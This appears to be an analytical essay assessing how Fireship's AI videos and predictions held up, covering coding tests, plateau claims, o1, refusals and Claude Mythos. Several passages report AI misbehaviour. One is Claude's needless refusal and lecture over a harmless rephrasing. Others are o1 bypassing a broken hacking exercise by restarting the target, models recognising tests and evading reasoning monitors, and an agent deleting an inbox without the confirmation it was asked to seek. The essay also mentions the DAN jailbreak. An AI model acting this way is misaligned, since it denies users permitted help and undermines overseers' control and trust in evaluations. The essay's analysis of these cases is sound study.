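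Simon Willison has a similar homemade test, in which he asks each model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He says pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and he jokes that no AI lab would train a model for something so ridiculous. Delaney's runes test stops being useful sooner, because once Svelte 5 was out and other people were publishing code for it, new models could learn the answer from their training data.

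### GPT-5 takes the runes test

Delaney used the runes test again a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT-5 is here... Can it win back programmers?* (Fireship, 2025) came out on 8 August, the day after the launch. According to BriefRead's machine-made summary, GPT-5 quickly wrote an impressive-looking application that crashed with a server error because the model had used runes incorrectly and invented rules about them. GPT-5 then found and fixed the mistake, and the finished application worked and looked good.

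Judged on a single attempt, GPT-5 had therefore failed where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed a year earlier, even though there was far more Svelte 5 code to learn from by the time GPT-5 was tested. Delaney gave GPT-5 credit for the repair and didn't conclude that it was the worse programmer. Counting repairs is a better way to judge a coding model, because programmers routinely send an error message back and ask for a fix.

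He concluded that GPT-5 showed promise but wasn't powerful enough to replace programmers. He noted that it cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. He also criticised a misleading axis in OpenAI's charts and, according to Chaindesk's summary, discussed a gap between expectations and GPT-5's result on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

Other assessments from the launch period broadly support Delaney's mixed verdict. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5's Rough Takeoff* reports that GPT-5 fell behind competing models on some independent tests of abstract reasoning. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, GPT-5 scored 74.9% by OpenAI's own figures, against 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, a difference of about two tasks out of about 500. The reviewer in *GPT-5 has Arrived* also mocked the charts and noticed hallucinations in OpenAI's demonstration,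 but thought free users would get a significantly more intelligent model. The price was arguably the best reason for a programmer to switch.

The ending of the video is less convincing. According to BriefRead, Delaney says the real power of AI comes from combining it with existing technologies, then introduces the sponsor, DreamFlow, which sells an AI tool for building apps. His conclusion may well be right, but it's also a convenient lead-in to the advertisement.

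### Claude Design and Google's launches

In the first half of 2026, Fireship's video *Claude just got another superpower* covered Claude Opus 4.7 and tested a different skill with Claude Design, Anthropic's tool for turning sketches or rough ideas into interactive designs. Fireship used the tool to design an iPhone app called "Horse Tinder" and uploaded a design system, a set of rules for colours, fonts and components that Claude was supposed to follow. According to a machine-made summary, the design was reasonably complete, but Claude struggled to follow the brand guidelines and to correct details such as the colour of an icon. Fireship judged the result still some distance from something a company could publish.

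This test has an advantage over the runes test, because viewers can see for themselves whether an icon is the wrong colour. But it is harder to check against independent evaluations, because coding benchmarks measure whether a program works, and a program can work with the wrong icons. The video also mentions that users were arguing online about whether Opus 4.7 had become worse at some tasks, but one app design couldn't settle that dispute.

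Fireship gave its most enthusiastic verdict on a Google launch in the title of its August 2025 video on Nano Banana, which mentioned Photoshop. The model had already ranked first among image editors on LMArena, so the excitement had a basis. But LMArena voters compared it with other AI models, so the ranking doesn't show that it can replace Photoshop.

Google's larger launch that year was Gemini 3, on 18 November. Fireship's video the next day was about an outage at Cloudflare, a company that many websites depend on, and none of the videos near the top of LunarCrush's listing is a test of Gemini 3. A quick verdict would have been hard to get right. Two people gave Gemini 3 Pro the same programming puzzle, which had been published two days before the launch, and one got a correct answer while the other got a wrong one.

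The companies' own scores were also very close, as figures collected by Willison show:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, highest setting | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |

If these scores were the models' true success rates on Delaney's kind of task, one attempt each would correctly rank OpenAI's model above Google's about 19% of the time, reverse them about 17% of the time, and otherwise tie. When the attempts didn't tie, the result would be hardly more reliable than a coin toss. The benchmark doesn't establish which model is better either, because chance typically moves a score on 500 such tasks by about two points.

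Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and called it the best model in the world for coding. Willison (2025) named the problem in the title of his post that day, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. By his count, the supposedly best model changed five times that month, "depending mostly on vibes".

### What longer reviews add

Some reviewers on YouTube spend much more time on a model. In *Fable 5*, a 29-minute review from June 2026, forrestknight (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 check code for security flaws, add features to existing programs in two languages and build an app from a written specification. He called it the best coding model he had used, a verdict of the sort Delaney might also have reached in a day. But he found that it was roughly ten times slower and five times more expensive per task than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5,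 and that it switched to Opus 4.8 whenever a request touched on subjects such as cybersecurity. A programmer deciding whether to use Fable 5 every day needs to know these things, and building a single web application would probably not reveal them.

Theo, another of the three most popular video creators in the State of JavaScript survey, reached a similar verdict. According to YouTube Summaries, he distrusted Fable 5's score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, because the tasks mostly involve recreating changes already in the training data. He still called it the best, citing its 30% on the hardest part of a different coding benchmark, where Opus 4.8 scored 13% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

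The choice of task still matters at this level. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a new benchmark based on Opus Magnum, a puzzle game about building machines. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did best, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Someone who tested only these puzzles would have thought poorly of Opus 4.8, even though it beat GPT-5.5 on the hard coding tasks.

Even a careful verdict can go out of date quickly. On 24 July, six weeks after forrestknight's review, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Willison (2026) hadn't had time to try the model, but noted that it was already ahead of Fable 5 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

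## What the series has said about AI progress, jobs and risk, and how it has held up

Delaney's verdicts on individual models can go out of date in weeks, but he also makes broader statements about where AI is heading, the oldest of which are now more than three years old. Most are part of a joke, so it takes some care to work out what he actually predicted.

### Chess engines and the programming teacher

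The GPT-4 episode of March 2023 contains one real forecast about programming. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on LeetCode, a site with puzzles like those in job interviews, where it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Delaney compared GPT-4 with early chess engines and predicted that good programmers had about ten years, until around 2033, before they fell hopelessly behind at such puzzles.

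It took about two and a half years. In August 2025, an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, and only five of the 330 human contestants did better. A month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. Delaney was right about the direction of progress but much too cautious about its speed. However, most paid programming lacks the exact instructions and automatic tests that come with contest problems, so these results are better evidence of AI's ability to solve puzzles than of its effect on jobs.

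Some of his smaller predictions also came true early. He told viewers to wait a few months for GPT-4 to reach GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and GitHub announced a GPT-4 version a week later. He expected documentation pages to have built-in AI tutors within months, but Supabase, a competitor of Firebase, had already added a chatbot to its documentation that February.

His claim that the programming teacher "is now obsolete" is mostly a joke, since he was still publishing tutorials in 2026. His serious prediction, in VoiceTube's transcript, is that elite programmers will need to be good at prompting an AI instead of searching Google. This was a good guess about how the work would change, but it doesn't address who would be hired to do it.

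So far, young workers seem to have had more trouble than teachers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure covers many occupations, but an earlier version of the research found a similar drop among young software developers since late 2022. Technology companies were also cutting back then after their pandemic hiring, and interest rates had risen, so it is hard to say how much of the drop AI caused. Still, the findings suggest more trouble for young programmers than for the experienced ones a viewer might have thought the episode was warning.

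### The plateau of July 2024

By the Llama 3.1 episode of 24 July 2024, Delaney had become much less impressed. He said that several companies had trained massive models and that "they're all plateauing at the same level of capability". In his view, there had been one huge leap, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and only small gains since. He jokingly compared this to aircraft, which went from propellers to jets but never got "lightspeed engines". But he was serious about the plateau, and added that artificial superintelligence was "nowhere in sight".

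He had some evidence for a plateau. On MMLU, the best models of July 2024 scored between about 87% and 89%, hardly better than GPT-4's 86.4% sixteen months earlier. But MMLU was a poor test for a plateau, because scores were already close to the maximum. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) had estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score had risen from about 36% for GPT-4 to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Delaney's own runes test was also evidence against a plateau, since only Claude had passed it.

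The timing was weak evidence too. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Delaney was speaking less than a year and a half after GPT-4. Even at the same pace, the next leap wouldn't have been due until about the end of 2025. When several companies catch up with a leader that hasn't yet released its next model, it also looks just like a plateau.

In July 2024 it was therefore reasonable to conclude that the leading chatbots had become similar for everyday use and that no company had a large public lead. There was also reason to doubt that making the same kind of model bigger would be enough, but not to conclude that progress had stopped. The next day, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point short of a gold medal, and seven weeks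 later OpenAI released o1.

Later results largely contradict the idea that AI progress had plateaued. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Few mathematicians could come close to that score, though it doesn't make GPT-6 Astra superintelligent at everything.

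### The o1 episode

Delaney soon took the claim back. He opens The Code Report of 13 September 2024, the day after o1 came out, by saying "I thought it plateaued", and adds that he "couldn't have been more wrong". By the end of the episode, however, he concludes that o1 is "not fundamentally game-changing" and is basically GPT-4 "with the ability to recursively prompt itself".

That last description leaves out what was new about o1, which was its training. Anyone could already write a program that sent GPT-4's answer back to it and asked for the next step, but this didn't change GPT-4, which could only use the reasoning skill it already had. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, letting the model attempt problems and adjusting its parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. Over many problems, the model got better at checking its work, noticing mistakes and trying another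 approach. When given a question, o1 writes its reasoning before its answer, in what Delaney correctly calls reasoning tokens. Users can't see these tokens but pay $60 per million for them.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) has figures that help separate the effect of training from that of repetition. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, GPT-4o solved about 9% of the problems in a single attempt and 13% when the most common answer from 64 attempts counted. In a single attempt, o1 solved 74%. Choosing the most common answer isn't the same as having a model build on its earlier answers, but the gap is too large for extra tries to be a likely explanation.

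Delaney explains the reinforcement learning halfway through the episode, so his conclusion contradicts his own account. He was also right to call the benchmarks "dubious", though he missed a good reason to doubt them. He reports that o1 rose from the 11th to the 93rd percentile on Codeforces and passed the gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Both results came from a version OpenAI had trained further for programming contests, which his viewers couldn't use. With the 50 submissions that contestants get, that version reached only the 49th percentile at the olympiad.

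In his own, more useful test, he asked GPT-4o and o1 to build an old DOS trading game in C with a graphical interface. He had spent about a hundred hours recreating the game himself years earlier. GPT-4o's code didn't compile at first, and a few more prompts produced a working game with very limited logic. o1's code compiled right away and followed all his requirements, but when he played the game, he got stuck in an endless loop with a police officer, and asking for fixes produced more bugs. He also said that o1 could count the Rs in "strawberry", then admitted that it had failed when he tried it.

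"Impressive but buggy" was a fair verdict for a programmer deciding whether to pay for o1 that week, but "not fundamentally game-changing" was wrong as a judgment on reasoning models. Four months later, Delaney told viewers that another reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, had shocked Wall Street, and reasoning models also produced the contest results of 2025. He had half expected to be wrong. Just before signing off in the o1 video, he tells viewers not to listen to him, because he is like a "horse influencer in 1910" who assures other horses that a car won't take their jobs.

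### Refusals and regulation

Delaney usually treats a model's safety limits as an annoyance. In the GPT-4 episode, he presents the model's refusal of more forbidden requests as bad news because it will disappoint fans of "DAN", a prompt for getting round ChatGPT's rules. In the Gemini episode, he says GPT-4 has since been "neutered and lobotomized for your safety". In the Llama episode, he looks forward to "amazing uncensored" versions that other people will make from Meta's weights.

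Delaney's joke about lobotomy implies that safety training made GPT-4 less capable. Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher with early access to GPT-4, said in a 2023 talk that its drawings of a unicorn got worse as OpenAI trained it for safety. But OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a set of exams before and after its training with human feedback, which included safety training, and the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but did not blame safety training. Delaney may well have noticed a real change, but he gives no evidence for his explanation.

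His complaint about Claude 3 is better. According to The Code Report, Claude refused to rephrase "apex alpha male" and lectured him for four paragraphs, while Gemini and GPT-4 did it. This kind of refusal protects nobody, and Anthropic had admitted that earlier Claude models refused too many harmless requests. But he lists this refusal alongside Claude's refusal to give him tips for overthrowing the government, and a viewer could easily conclude that the two are equally silly.

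In July 2024, he says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had "practically begged the government" to regulate AI a year earlier, yet the promised "Skynet human extinction event" hadn't happened. Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for the most powerful future models, but he hadn't predicted extinction within a year.

A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about a small yearly risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe and that it carries none. After one such year, the probability of the first view should fall only from 50% to about 49%. Criticism of Altman's motives is fairer, because licensing can protect a company that is already ahead. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, arguing that regulation belonged at the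 federal level.

In the o1 episode, Delaney mocks the old warnings about GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 and released in full nine months later, and calls o1 "just another benign AI tool" until someone proves otherwise. But OpenAI's own safety report, published with o1, raised the risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from low to medium. It also described a security exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and made it print the secret that o1 was supposed to obtain by hacking. The incident did no harm, but programmers would have found it at least as interesting as the strawberry test.

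### The planted sentence

The Claude 3 episode ends with a memory test in which a tester hides one sentence in a very long text and asks a question that requires it. Delaney gives the example of a line from *Infinite Jest* in the middle of *War and Peace*. In the actual test, an Anthropic employee hid a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and start-ups. Claude found it and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. "In other words, it appears to have become self-aware," Delaney says. He then quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who said he was rooting for the machines.

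The remark is hardly evidence of consciousness, the subject of the joke. A sentence about pizza is obviously out of place among essays on programming, and a model can learn from its training data that people set such tests. The serious problem is that companies use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, although engineers had deliberately programmed them to cheat.

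Since then this has become a practical problem for AI companies. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety checks that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for this suspicion, it sometimes behaved worse. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023, though none of this shows that these models are hiding a dangerous plan. Delaney told viewers about an early case, but the joke distracted from the useful part.

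### Agents, jobs and the bubble since 2025

In 2025 Fireship's videos were more often about how to use AI for programming than about whether it would replace programmers. In a March video Delaney called vibe coding a "mind virus". By October he wrote that AI coding "may be overhyped" but that experienced developers could do it responsibly with the right tools, according to LunarCrush's copy of the video description. Fireship also continued to joke about safety incidents. After xAI's Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, the channel asked in the description of its Grok 4 video whether Grok was still doing so.

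Delaney repeats the plateau claim in the round-up of 14 January 2026. According to WordSpike, he says language models have levelled off without reaching true intelligence, and cites the disappointing launch of GPT-5. He also says AI coding tools are "still nowhere close to replacing human engineers" and will create work for "code janitors" who clean up after them. He points to a US government forecast of 15% growth in software development jobs through 2034.

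This was a worse time to claim a plateau than July 2024, because he had already been wrong once and had seen what reasoning models could do. The jobs claim is harder to judge. A month later, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. They still had their jobs, so "not replaced" was right, but "nowhere close" looked doubtful once the tools were doing what many people think of as the main part of the job. The 15% is a forecast of total employment, which can grow while beginners struggle to get hired.

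Delaney also expected the AI bubble to last several more years despite irrational valuations, and thought stock market listings by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be a sign that the end was near. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Those figures fit either a bubble or a fast-growing business that spends heavily.

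His view of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, changed more. Fireship's *The wild rise of OpenClaw* (2026) introduced two million viewers to an agent that runs day and night on the user's hardware and receives instructions through apps like Telegram. According to Summify's machine-made summary, the 17 February video about subscription software described agents as a threat to a whole industry. This is hard to reconcile with a plateau five weeks earlier, unless existing models were already good enough and only lacked the right software around them. That view is defensible, but it makes the plateau much less reassuring for programmers.

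Agents also make some risks easier to understand. On 23 February, Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete their inbox. The user couldn't stop it from their phone and had to run to the computer. Fireship's *I finally found a use case for OpenClaw* mentions the agent's security controversies but presents it as useful, with printer repair as the example, which seems a sensible balance for that task.

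### Claude Mythos

*Claude Mythos is too dangerous for public consumption* (10 April 2026) is Delaney's most detailed treatment of a safety claim. Anthropic had announced that Mythos could find serious security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave a group of large companies access so that they could fix their software first.

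According to a study guide to the video, Fireship describes this as a familiar playbook in which a company spreads fear, presents itself as the responsible guardian and then sells restricted access. The video also has two more specific objections:

- Mythos was said to succeed in 84% of its attempts to exploit Firefox. But Anthropic had tested it on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, with the sandbox (which keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer) and other defences switched off.
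- Finding the OpenBSD bug took about 1,000 parallel runs and nearly $20,000 of computing. With the same budget, older models might have found similar bugs.

The Firefox objection is excellent, and is the same kind of check Delaney had made on Gemini's benchmark scores. The second objection is much less reassuring. Criminal gangs and governments can afford $20,000. If an older model that anyone could rent could do the same, keeping Mythos private would have achieved less, but OpenBSD users would have been in more danger.

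daily.dev's summary gives the video's conclusion as a genuine improvement that is almost certainly not an existential threat. So far this has held up, though it sets a low bar. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers often used cheap open models. The agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

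It is reasonable to mock announcements like this one, because a company that calls its model too dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is, and outsiders usually can't check the claim. Some people immediately believed the most dramatic version. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic has built an AI that can break into "almost any computer on Earth". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes how the columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about a war to warn New York Times readers about Mythos. A viewer who learned that the Firefox test ran without a sandbox was better informed than someone who knew only the headline claims.

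The case against the playbook joke is that it works equally well on false and true warnings. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 to write spam and fake news, while Anthropic was describing specific bugs that the software's maintainers could confirm and fix. If a warning leads people to fix their software in time, little happens, and the warning looks like hype. Many of Fireship's viewers maintain software, so it matters whether such a video prompts them to install security updates promptly or only amuses them.
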